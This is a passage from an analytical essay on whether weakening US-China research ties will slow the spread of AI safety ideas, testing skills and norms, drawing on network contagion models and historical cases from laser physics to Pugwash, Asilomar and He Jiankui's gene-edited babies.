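When fear ends a collaboration, both researchers may still have wanted it. Scientists of Chinese origin in the US, on whom joint work has depended, are the most likely to give up such ties. New partnerships are also being lost, so the number of joint papers may keep falling for years as older partners retire and nobody replaces them.

That is a particular problem for AI safety. AI companies began testing for dangerous abilities so recently that few American and Chinese researchers in that area can have formed partnerships before the investigations, so almost any tie between them would have to be new.

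Less may be lost when ties weaken because Chinese researchers no longer need American help. Wagner argues that the collaborations most likely to end are those with the least scientific value, and the people involved can still meet, read each other's work and start again when a project requires it. A Chinese laboratory that can train a model without help might still want an American partner to check a safety test. But lifting restrictions would not restore the old share of joint papers, because China's research community would still be far larger than it was.

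Ties lost to fear should in principle be easier to restore, since governments can change the rules, but trust may return slowly. According to *Pandora's Box*, Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers and promised to repair relations. Xie and colleagues' survey ended in March 2022, just after the China Initiative did, so it cannot show whether the fear has faded. Some scientists have also built new careers around safer subjects. Gang Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics, according to Li, Ma and colleagues.

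## Network models and experiments: what weaker ties should do to the spread of ideas and practices

US-China research ties in AI have weakened relative to the size of the field. Whether that slows the spread of safety work depends on how it passes from person to person. Sociological theories predict that weaker ties modestly reduce the spread of ideas that people can pick up from one conversation, and have a larger effect on habits that people adopt only after several peers have.

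### Weak ties and brokers

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) defined a tie's strength as a combination of time spent together, emotional intensity, mutual confiding and exchange of favours. He argued that acquaintances do more than close friends to carry news between distant groups.

If Ann is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably meet through her and get on, since each of them resembles her. News can then travel between Ann and Ben through Carla as well as directly. A bridge, which is a tie that provides the only path between two people, is therefore almost always a weak tie. If someone tells a rumour only to close friends, those friends will soon hear it again from each other, while an acquaintance may take it to a group that has never heard it.

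Coauthors can talk every week for a year, so many of them have fairly strong ties by this definition. But a collaboration between coauthors in different countries often links two sets of colleagues who have little other contact. Network researchers call this a long tie, and its length matters more for spreading news than how close the two coauthors are.

In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), the sociologist Ronald Burt studied people who hold such ties. He asked managers at a large American electronics company how to improve its supply chain, and had senior managers rate the answers. Brokers, whose contacts spanned otherwise separate groups, were more likely to offer ideas and got better ratings. Burt argued that people within a group tend to think alike, so someone familiar with two groups sees options that others miss. (Another possible explanation is that people with good ideas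 attract a wider range of contacts.) A researcher who has worked in both Berkeley and Beijing might similarly notice that a test common in one city would solve a problem in the other.

Granovetter thought that weak ties would help to spread almost anything, but he expected risky or deviant activities to need more early adopters to set off a chain reaction, because people resist them. He also cited a study of public health programmes in which prominent figures led the adoption of uncontroversial programmes and marginal figures led the adoption of controversial ones, apparently because the prominent figures wanted to protect their reputations. If AI researchers behave similarly, well-known laboratories might be quick to pass on a new idea about safety but slow to adopt a norm that other researchers consider eccentric.

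### Simple and complex contagion

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that Granovetter's principle fails for behaviour that is demanding, risky or controversial. News and diseases spread by simple contagion, in which one contact is enough. Such behaviour often spreads by complex contagion, in which a person adopts it only after contact with at least two people who already have, and repeated contact with the same person is not enough.

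Several of their reasons apply to AI safety. A behaviour may be worthwhile only when others do it too, as with delaying a release for testing. A claim may lack credibility until several people confirm it, so a researcher who doubts a new test for deception when one American vouches for it might believe three. And an engineer who asks for more testing looks less odd if respected peers have asked for it too.

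Complex contagions need wide bridges, made up of several ties between the same two groups. Centola and Macy worked out the minimum width on a ring in which everyone knows their nearest neighbours. If each person needs *a* adopting contacts, the bridge needs

W = a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1) / 2

ties. It takes *a* ties to convince the first person in the new group. The second person can count the first as a contact and so needs one fewer tie from outside, and so on. One tie is enough for a simple contagion, but a contagion that requires two contacts needs three ties, and one that requires three contacts needs six.

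They then simulated 40,000 people with eight contacts each, and replaced local ties with ties to random people. This always made simple contagions spread faster. Contagions that required two contacts benefited from some random ties, but failed to spread at all once about 10% of ties were random. Those that required three contacts failed at about 3%. The random ties reached distant people but rarely reached the same person twice, and each one replaced a local tie that had helped to reinforce the behaviour.

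In these simulations, people with many contacts were not especially good at spreading complex contagions. A well-connected manager hears about an innovation early but also sees how many colleagues have not adopted it. Those colleagues matter when people respond to the share of their contacts who have adopted rather than the number. A Chinese researcher whose domestic circle has doubled might then need twice as many American contacts to be persuaded.

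Distance need not prevent complex contagion. *Complex contagions (2022)*, a review chapter, notes that wide bridges can span long geographic distances, for example among large groups of peers on social media. A laboratory in Beijing and one in California whose members all know each other could therefore pass on a norm that a single pair of correspondents could not.

### An online experiment

In 2007, Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola 2010) tested whether behaviour spreads better through clustered networks. Centola recruited 1,528 people through health websites and gave each a fixed set of six or eight anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour was registering for an online health forum. Nobody outside the experiment could see the forum, so neither advertising nor outside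 friends could affect the result. Whenever someone registered, each of their buddies received an email, so a participant with three registered buddies received three.

Centola ran six trials, each with two networks of the same size, between 98 and 144 people. In one network, a participant's buddies were buddies with each other. In the other, he rewired the ties at random, which removed most of this overlap. He assigned participants to the networks at random, started the spread in each network with one person and let it run for three weeks.

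On average, 53.8% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. Participants were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email had a smaller additional effect. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. Returning matters for safety norms, which do little good if people follow them once and then stop. However, Centola did not randomly assign the number of emails, and people who registered only after a second one may have differed from those who registered after the first.

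The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement matters, but it does not show how much losing ties hinders the spread of norms. Both networks in each trial had the same number of ties, so the experiment tested only how ties are arranged. Registering for a website is also a much smaller commitment than delaying a product. Centola expected behaviour that requires more commitment to need even more reinforcement, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Some people also registered after a single email, so reinforcement was not always necessary.

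### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how the loss of ties might affect the two kinds of contagion. Suppose that a receiving community has 1,000 researchers and that T ties from abroad each fall on one of them at random. The chance that a given researcher has exactly k foreign contacts is

P(k) = C(T, k) × (1/1000)^k × (999/1000)^(T − k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k ties out of T. With 200 ties, 81.9% of researchers have no foreign contact and 16.4% have exactly one. That leaves about 181 people with at least one contact, of whom 17 or 18 have two or more. With 100 ties, the figures drop to about 95 and 5.

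When ties are scarce, the number of people with at least k foreign contacts is roughly proportional to T^k, where T is the number of ties. Halving the ties therefore roughly halves the entry points for a simple contagion, which requires one contact, but cuts those for a complex contagion that requires two to about a quarter. If people needed three contacts, the number would fall to about an eighth.

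These figures assume that every foreign partner already follows the practice and that nobody at home does. If only half of the partners follow it, there are fewer entry points, but halving the ties still has about the same proportional effect. Once some people at home have adopted the practice, a researcher with one foreign contact and one colleague who follow it would reach a threshold of two. But if 17 adopters work in 17 different laboratories, each of their colleagues may know only one adopter, and the practice could spread no further.

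The most doubtful assumption is that ties fall at random. The table gives average results for several other arrangements, all of them invented.

| Arrangement | Ties | People with at least one foreign contact | People with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ties | 200 | 181 | 17.5 |
| Random ties, halved | 100 | 95 | 4.6 |
| Community grows to 2,000, ties unchanged | 200 | 190 | 9.3 |
| 20 brokers with five ties each, plus 100 random ties | 200 | 115 | 24.7 |
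| The same, after the brokers lose their ties | 100 | 95 | 4.7 |
| The same, after the random ties disappear | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 22 joint papers with three authors from each country | 198 | 66 | 66 |
| 11 such papers | 99 | 33 | 33 |

The row where the community doubles may be closest to China's situation, because the number of joint papers has changed much less than the size of Chinese AI research. In that row, the number of people with at least one foreign contact rises slightly, to 190. The number with two or more falls by almost half, and their share of the community falls to about a quarter of its old level. A complex contagion could therefore become harder to pass on even if no ties disappeared.

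In the rows for joint papers, by contrast, norms lose no more than ideas do. A paper with three authors from each country creates nine ties between the countries and gives each Chinese author three American contacts, so halving the number of such papers halves the entry points for both kinds of contagion. But if the three American authors all test their models because the head of their laboratory insists on it, a Chinese coauthor might reasonably count them as one source rather than three independent ones.

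In most of these arrangements, ideas can still enter by many routes, even without counting published papers. Demanding practices and norms have fewer routes and may lose a larger share of them. The prediction is therefore that safety ideas will keep crossing between the US and China, while these practices and norms will cross less. The prediction is less clear for testing skills, which include tacit knowledge. One long collaboration might teach someone more about running a test than five brief ones, and a model that only counts contacts cannot capture the difference.

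### If brokers are the first to go

In the example with 20 brokers, the effect of losing ties depends greatly on who loses them, even though the count of joint ties would be the same in both cases. If the brokers lose theirs, the number of people with at least one foreign contact falls by only a sixth, while the number with two or more falls by about four fifths. If the random ties disappear, most people lose their only foreign contact, but 20 of the 25 people with two or more keep theirs.

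It is unclear whether brokers were the first to leave US-China collaborations. Scientists of Chinese origin in the US, many of whom are well placed to act as brokers, reported the most fear of working with China, but Aghion and colleagues found that long-standing partnerships survived better than new ones.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives some idea of how few people can connect research communities. It examines 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and distinguishes AI safety, which covers problems such as deceptive models and catastrophic risk, from AI ethics, which covers problems such as bias and accountability. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of coauthorship ties were within one category.

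Roytburg and Miller then found the shortest chains of coauthors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, less than a tenth of the total, the share of ties between categories fell from 16.9% to 9.3%.

Most of this concentration probably arises because a few people have a great many coauthors, not because of the divide between safety and ethics. The top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the authors' labels at random, and on 38.3% when they rewired the ties instead. The two groups are also less separate than the 83.1% figure implies, since just over half of the authors in the network had published work that used terms from both fields.

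The study is relevant even though it does not compare countries, because a network with a few prolific coauthors will depend on them whether it is divided by country or by something else. Restricting the travel or funding of a few dozen well-placed researchers could therefore do more damage than one would expect from the number of lost papers. But removing someone from the shortest chain between two people often lengthens the chain without disconnecting the two. A longer chain matters less for an idea that survives retelling than for a skill that people have to learn directly.

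### When one contact is sometimes enough

In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), Eckles, Mossel and colleagues disputed the claim that long ties are bad for complex contagion. Their model keeps a threshold of two adopting contacts, but people with only one have a small chance, q, of adopting in each round.

On a ring of n people, each of whom knows the two nearest neighbours on either side, a behaviour takes at least n/4 rounds to reach everyone. Eckles and colleagues kept the ties between immediate neighbours and replaced the others with random long ties. The behaviour would then get stuck if people never adopted it below the threshold. With a small chance of adopting below the threshold, it spreads from neighbour to neighbour until the stretch of adopters is long enough that someone on the far side of the ring has long ties to two people in it. A new outbreak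 then begins there.

For large networks, they proved that the behaviour then almost always reaches everyone in fewer than

4 × (√n / q) × (log log n)²

rounds. This is faster than the original ring as long as q is well above 1/√n. Higher thresholds require a larger q. For a threshold of θ contacts, it has to exceed roughly n^(−1/θ), or about 3% for a threshold of two in a community of 1,000, and 10% for a threshold of three. (These percentages are only rough guides, because the proof concerns very large networks and leaves out a slowly growing factor.)

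Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges, with q set at 5%. In all five sets, the behaviour spread faster when they rewired 10% of the ties at random. Adding random ties also sped up the spread more than adding ties between people with a mutual contact. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped it up more than adding 25% more ties between people with a mutual contact.

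The loss of US-China ties is no less worrying given this result, because cross-border ties are long ties, and if long ties speed up the spread of norms, losing them slows it down. In the worked example with random ties, suppose that everyone with two foreign contacts adopts a practice immediately and that those with one have a 5% chance of adopting it in each round. After one round, halving the ties cuts the number of adopters to roughly a third of its original level, from about 26 to 9. After 20 rounds, it cuts the number to roughly half, from about 123 to 63, which is the same proportional loss as for a simple contagion. Losing ties might therefore reduce the spread of norms much more than the spread of ideas in the short run, but not in the long run.

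The effect of random ties on complex contagion depends on whether adopters stick with the behaviour. Centola and Macy had also tried uncertain thresholds, and found that random ties still slowed complex contagion. But people in their model constantly reconsidered and often gave the behaviour up, which adopters rarely do in the model by Eckles and colleagues.

AI safety includes both behaviours that last once adopted and behaviours that are easily dropped. A team that has learned to run a difficult test will not quickly forget how, so testing skills probably fit the model of Eckles and colleagues better. But a company can drop a norm of testing before release as soon as a rival announces a better AI model. Centola and Macy's pessimism about isolated long ties therefore seems more justified for norms than for skills.

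### Possible benefits of separation

Weaker ties could also have advantages. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) showed that scientists can sometimes do better as a group when they know less about each other's results.

He gives the example of four doctors choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is actually better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. By bad luck, both get slightly discouraging results. When all four share what they know, even the most optimistic doctor's estimate drops to 46%, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If she had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have kept using the new treatment, with a chance to discover that it was better.

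Zollman simulated groups of scientists in this position. Groups whose members saw only their neighbours' results found the better option more often than groups whose members saw everyone's, but took much longer. In a comparison of all possible networks of up to six people, sparser networks were generally more reliable but slower.

If all AI safety researchers shared early results, they might abandon a promising way of detecting deception in models after two bad trials. American and Chinese researchers who worked separately might keep testing different methods long enough to find out which ones work.

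Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with other settings and found that sparse networks help only when there are few researchers, each round produces little data and the options have nearly equal success rates. Zollman had set those rates at 50% and 50.1%. With six researchers and a better option that succeeded 51% of the time, the sparse network's advantage shrank to about 2 percentage points, and at 53% it effectively vanished. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that communities have better ways to improve their research than cutting connections.

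Safety research may meet one of these conditions, since it is often hard to tell which of two methods works better. But each country has far more than a handful of AI researchers. The most reliable networks in Zollman's study were still connected, so a good answer could eventually reach everyone. Complete separation between the US and China would preserve different approaches but stop either country from learning that the other's was better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes sparse networks as one of several ways to maintain a range of solutions. Another is for individuals to be slow to change their minds.

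Delay can also do harm when safety is at stake. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that preserve different approaches can keep scientists from agreeing quickly on a successful one. If researchers in one country find a dangerous flaw in a widely used training method, a slow exchange of results could leave developers in the other using the method for months. Zollman's argument is about which method is best, so it gives no reason to welcome the slower spread of a norm such as testing before release.

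### Imitation, training and law

Practices can also spread between organisations whose researchers never write papers together. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described imitation, professional training and compulsion as three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike.

Organisations imitate others when they are unsure what to do. An AI company that has never written a safety policy can adapt a respected competitor's published one in a few weeks. It needs a reason to look responsible, but it doesn't need an American coauthor. Chinese companies' safety frameworks could therefore come to resemble American ones even if joint research stopped.

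Professional training spreads practices more slowly. People who have taken similar courses and read the same textbooks tend to agree on what counts as competent work, wherever they are employed. DiMaggio and Powell include professional networks in this channel along with formal education, so it depends partly on the contacts that are now weakening. Chinese students who would once have learned American testing habits during a doctorate in California may now learn different ones in Beijing.

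Governments can compel developers to adopt a practice, and so can powerful customers or funders. A law that requires developers to test their models applies whether or not their engineers have any foreign contacts. Two governments could impose similar rules because they worry about the same dangers, or because one has copied the other. They could also impose different rules, which would make the two countries' practices diverge.

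These pressures act directly on the companies that release AI models, so they are a serious objection to the idea that norms need research ties. But DiMaggio and Powell stressed that organisations can become more alike without becoming better at what they do. For example, a company can obey a law that requires safety tests without employing anyone who can run them well.

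## Case histories: how skills and norms crossed earlier political divides

Scientists have lost touch across political divides before, and sociologists and historians have recorded what still passed between them. Five well-known episodes bear on AI safety. Because they aren't a random sample, they can show how skills and norms have crossed a divide, but not how often.

### Laser builders and sapphire crystals

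The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, and the sociologist Harry Collins looked for it in laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their staff.

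None of the people interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory that already had one, or exchanged staff with it. Four of the 12 links that passed on the skill involved people moving for a longer stay. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

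The experts often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one British group found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

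Competition made it harder for laboratories to learn from one another. No laboratory refused visitors outright, but some scientists answered only what they were asked, and newcomers do not know what to ask. The most helpful British laboratory was also the most advanced, apparently because it had little to fear from the others.

All these laboratories were in allied countries, so the laser case shows how hard a skill can be to pass on even without a political barrier. Collins later studied a case that did involve one. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had an extremely high quality factor, or Q, meaning that they keep vibrating for a long time after being set in motion. Physicists elsewhere wanted such crystals for gravitational-wave detectors. Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that the Russians had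 measured values up to 4 × 10⁸, while until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls "Chekhov" then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, without success. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists still believed him, because they had seen how carefully he worked. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after a week they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

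Some of what the Glasgow group learned from Chekhov could have been written in a paper, such as hanging the crystal from a very short thread and using a weaker vacuum for trial runs. But the thread also needed a little grease, and the right amount could not be put into words. The Russians had mentioned pork fat in a book published in English in 1985, and Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. The group said that the main thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a value after a morning of runs that agreed with each other, whereas Chekhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

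Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people pass on by working together:

- tricks that the expert conceals, or that a journal has no room for
- details that the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not think to ask about
- things that one can show but not describe
- habits that matter without either person realising it
- abilities that people use without knowing how, such as forming sentences in their own language

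He found no sign that the Moscow and Glasgow groups had exchanged anything of the last kind, since they already shared the same broad scientific language. The same is probably true of AI researchers in Beijing and San Francisco.

Most mistakes in testing what an AI model can do make it look less capable than it is, just as almost every mistake in suspending the sapphire crystal wastes energy and makes the Q look too low. A team that stops after a few consistent results may therefore miss a dangerous ability, as the Glasgow group missed the high Q.

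But AI researchers can copy software exactly, unlike a greased thread, so a published test probably leaves less to learn in person. Contact was not strictly necessary for sapphire either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian result using tungsten wire. Collins also suggests that, as a partial substitute for visits, scientists publish how many attempts a result took them and how many it still takes. AI developers could do this for safety tests with little extra work.

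### Science after 1914

The First World War cut scientific communities off from each other, which makes it possible to measure what they lost. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares the Allied countries, including Britain, France and later the US, with the Central Powers led by Germany. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

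The separation outlasted the First World War because Allied scientists organised a boycott. German scientists could not attend any international conference in 1919, and were still shut out of about half in 1925. The boycott officially ended in June 1926. Two years later Germany sent 106 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians, after sending none in 1920 or 1924.

Iaria and colleagues examined 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930. For each paper, they worked out what share of its references to recent research went to work from the author's own country (H), from other countries in the same camp, and from the opposing camp (O). Their main estimate is the change

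(O after 1914 − H after 1914) − (O before − H before)

which came to −0.22. Iaria and colleagues describe this as a decline of about 85% from the pre-war share. That makes the loss sound larger than it was, because the formula also counts the rise in domestic citations. (For references to the top 1% of research, the same calculation gives a fall of 131%, which would be impossible for a share on its own.) The three shares add up to about one, so one can work backwards from the yearly estimates. Before the war, roughly 26% of recent references went to the opposing camp. The figure dropped to about 7% around the end of the war, and averaged about 13% over the whole period after 1914. The share going to foreign allies hardly changed.

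Scientists went on citing the other camp's pre-war papers about as readily as before, so they probably cited fewer of its newer papers because they did not know about them, rather than out of spite. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike, which suggests that their research was diverging.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on scientists' own work by comparing fields that had relied on the best research from the opposing camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914 the American biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The result held when the researchers left out chemists, who were the most involved in making weapons, and when they allowed for differences in how the war affected each field and camp.

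This is good evidence that a severe break in contact slows the spread of ideas, but a poor guide to how much the current weakening of US-China ties would slow it, because the war stopped journals as well as meetings. Today anyone with an internet connection can read a new AI paper on the day it appears, and Chinese researchers still cite American work heavily. The speed of recovery is more relevant. By 1927 journals were arriving almost as quickly as before the war, but citations between the camps had not fully recovered by 1930. Part of that delay comes from the measure, which counts references to the previous five years of research.

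The period before the First World War also gives reason to doubt that contact alone creates shared norms. European scientists had never been so closely connected. Yet 14 German Nobel laureates in science signed a manifesto in October 1914 defending their country's conduct in Belgium, and leading chemists in several countries were soon working on poison gas.

### Scientists and Cold War arms control

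American and Soviet scientists had limited contact during the Cold War, but they used some of it to discuss how to avoid nuclear war. Their best-known forum was the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders. Participants were supposed to attend as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries.

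Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community. *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defines the term as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Governments turn to such experts when they are unsure what will happen or even what their own interests are. The experts gain lasting influence if they, or people who think like them, get posts inside the government.

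*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) argued that an American epistemic community played a key part in creating the international understanding of nuclear arms control. One of the community's ideas was that defending a country against missiles could make war more likely. If each superpower can still destroy the other after a surprise attack, neither has much reason to strike first. A good missile defence would put this ability to retaliate in doubt, and the other side might respond by building more missiles.

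Soviet scientists did not accept this reasoning at first. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recount that the Americans at Pugwash worked hard to persuade them. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. That September the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, credited Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty and five other agreements. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, reproduces his list, which includes treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. Millionshchikov had an interest in crediting Pugwash, since he was trying to persuade his government to keep supporting the group.

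*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the most detailed case for the scientists' influence on Moscow. It traces their work from Khrushchev's time to the early 1990s. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, found the argument powerful and agreed that the scientists' efforts were part of the reason Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests in 1985.

One objection is that governments signed these treaties because it suited them. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that both superpowers used arms control to protect their dominance. The 1963 test ban, for example, made it much harder for West Germany to develop its own bomb, which Moscow feared and Washington also wanted to prevent.

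*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives a similar account of the ABM Treaty. President Johnson proposed limits because he wanted to avoid an expensive and unpopular arms race. Under President Nixon, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard thought American missile defences would be far better than Soviet ones and wanted to build 12 sites. But the first phase survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard then began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress was willing to fund for the United States. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, they demanded a four-to-one advantage.

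So officials can support a safety agreement for reasons unrelated to safety. But other American officials did believe that missile defences were dangerous, and pushed for a ban. The Soviet government had at first rebuffed Johnson's proposal, but it accepted low limits in principle as soon as the US offered them in 1970. Conversations at Pugwash may have helped change minds in Moscow, but so may the cost of an arms race. Most plausibly, national interest decided whether and when there would be a treaty, and the scientists helped explain why missile defence was worth limiting. Haas concedes that the influence of expert networks depends heavily on how power is distributed between countries.

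Scientists' influence also depends on how each country makes decisions. Respected Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership, which could impose a policy once convinced. American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista argued that the reforms after 1989 left advocates of disarmament in the Soviet Union freer to speak but less able to get their policies adopted. A single well-connected scientist may therefore matter more in a centralised state, if its leaders want to listen.

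Today's dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts borrow much from Pugwash, but their situation differs. Evangelista points out that contact between Soviet and American scientists was rare and therefore special, whereas Chinese and Americans outside government meet far more often. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have similar access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could overrule the security establishment. Another difference is that private companies build most advanced AI models, so persuading a government would help only if it were willing and able to control those companies.

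### Biology after Asilomar

Molecular biologists created a safety norm of their own in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, because a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk.

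Scientists from many countries, including the Soviet Union, attended, and several governments soon adopted similar rules. In the US, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. Even biologists who did not care what their peers thought then had a reason to comply, because their laboratories could lose their grants.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly building up the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, one of the agreements that Millionshchikov credited to Pugwash. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes whose scientists worked on weapons, partly by using the new genetic methods to make microbes more dangerous. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent molecular biologist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was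 one of the programme's main advocates.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

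The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents in ordinary research, so it would be unfair to say that their norm failed to stop the Soviet programme. The more useful lesson is that ideas and norms can spread separately. Soviet weapons scientists could read Western papers on genetic engineering and use the methods without accepting any of the limits Western biologists had placed on them. The Biological Weapons Convention forbade their work but had no inspection system.

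The same thing could happen in AI. A company or government could publish a careful safety policy and exempt its secret projects from it, and researchers who wrote papers with its civilian scientists might never find out. AI differs in that companies sell most advanced models to the public, so outsiders can test them. They cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally or that a military keeps secret.

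### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. The method could have caused harmful changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA that they might pass on to their children, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent HIV infection.

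He had just the kind of career that should carry norms from one country to another. He took his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and did further research at Stanford before returning to China in 2012 to work at a university in Shenzhen. Michael Deem, who had supervised his doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was in China when some of the participants gave their consent. Deem's name also appeared on a paper about the twins that He submitted to a journal. Had the journal published it, bibliometric databases would have counted it as a US-China joint paper. (Deem's lawyers said that he had not done any research on human subjects.)

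He also knew the norm. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped host an international summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. He attended a smaller meeting on the ethics of gene editing in Berkeley in 2017. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none warned the public.

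One man's conduct is weak evidence of how contact affects most people. Many Chinese biologists have trained in the US, and hardly any have done anything similar. More than 120 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the experiment almost as soon as the news broke, which suggests that the norm was already well established in China. But China had lacked a way to enforce it. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but set no serious penalty.

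The Chinese authorities stopped He's research, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then adopted a new civil code, in force since January 2021, that requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. Since March 2021, its criminal law has also allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting a gene-edited embryo. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research of this kind.

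The US had reached a similar position in a different way. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve gene-edited embryos. International criticism probably hastened the Chinese reforms, but each country made the norm binding through its own law.

AI developers differ from He, who had little commercial or strategic value to the Chinese state. A government might be slower to punish a leading AI company for releasing a risky model, especially if it feared falling behind a rival. Harm from the model might also be harder to trace to a single decision than the birth of two children was.

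### Contact and enforcement

The evidence that personal contact helps spread skills is much stronger than the evidence that it helps spread norms. Collins watched a measurement fail without help and succeed with it. In the other cases, people who knew a norm, and often knew the foreigners who held it, still broke it when their government told them to or when nobody at home would stop them. Contact can teach people about a norm and some of the arguments for it, but funding agencies, courts and governments decide the consequences of ignoring it.

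If AI is similar, losing joint research should harm the skill of testing models more than it harms the rules about when companies must test them. None of these cases shows how many ties a norm needs to spread, so they cannot settle whether safety norms follow complex contagion.

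## Comparisons of safety documents and tests in the two countries

Since about 2019, the two countries' safety documents and tests have become more alike in most respects. They should have grown apart if weaker research ties had cut China off from American safety work. Chinese and American researchers now test models for many of the same dangers, although few Chinese developers publish results and China's regulators concentrate on banned content. But companies began publishing policies on dangerous abilities only in 2023, so there are no policies from when research ties were closer to compare them with.

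### Shared ideas in policy documents

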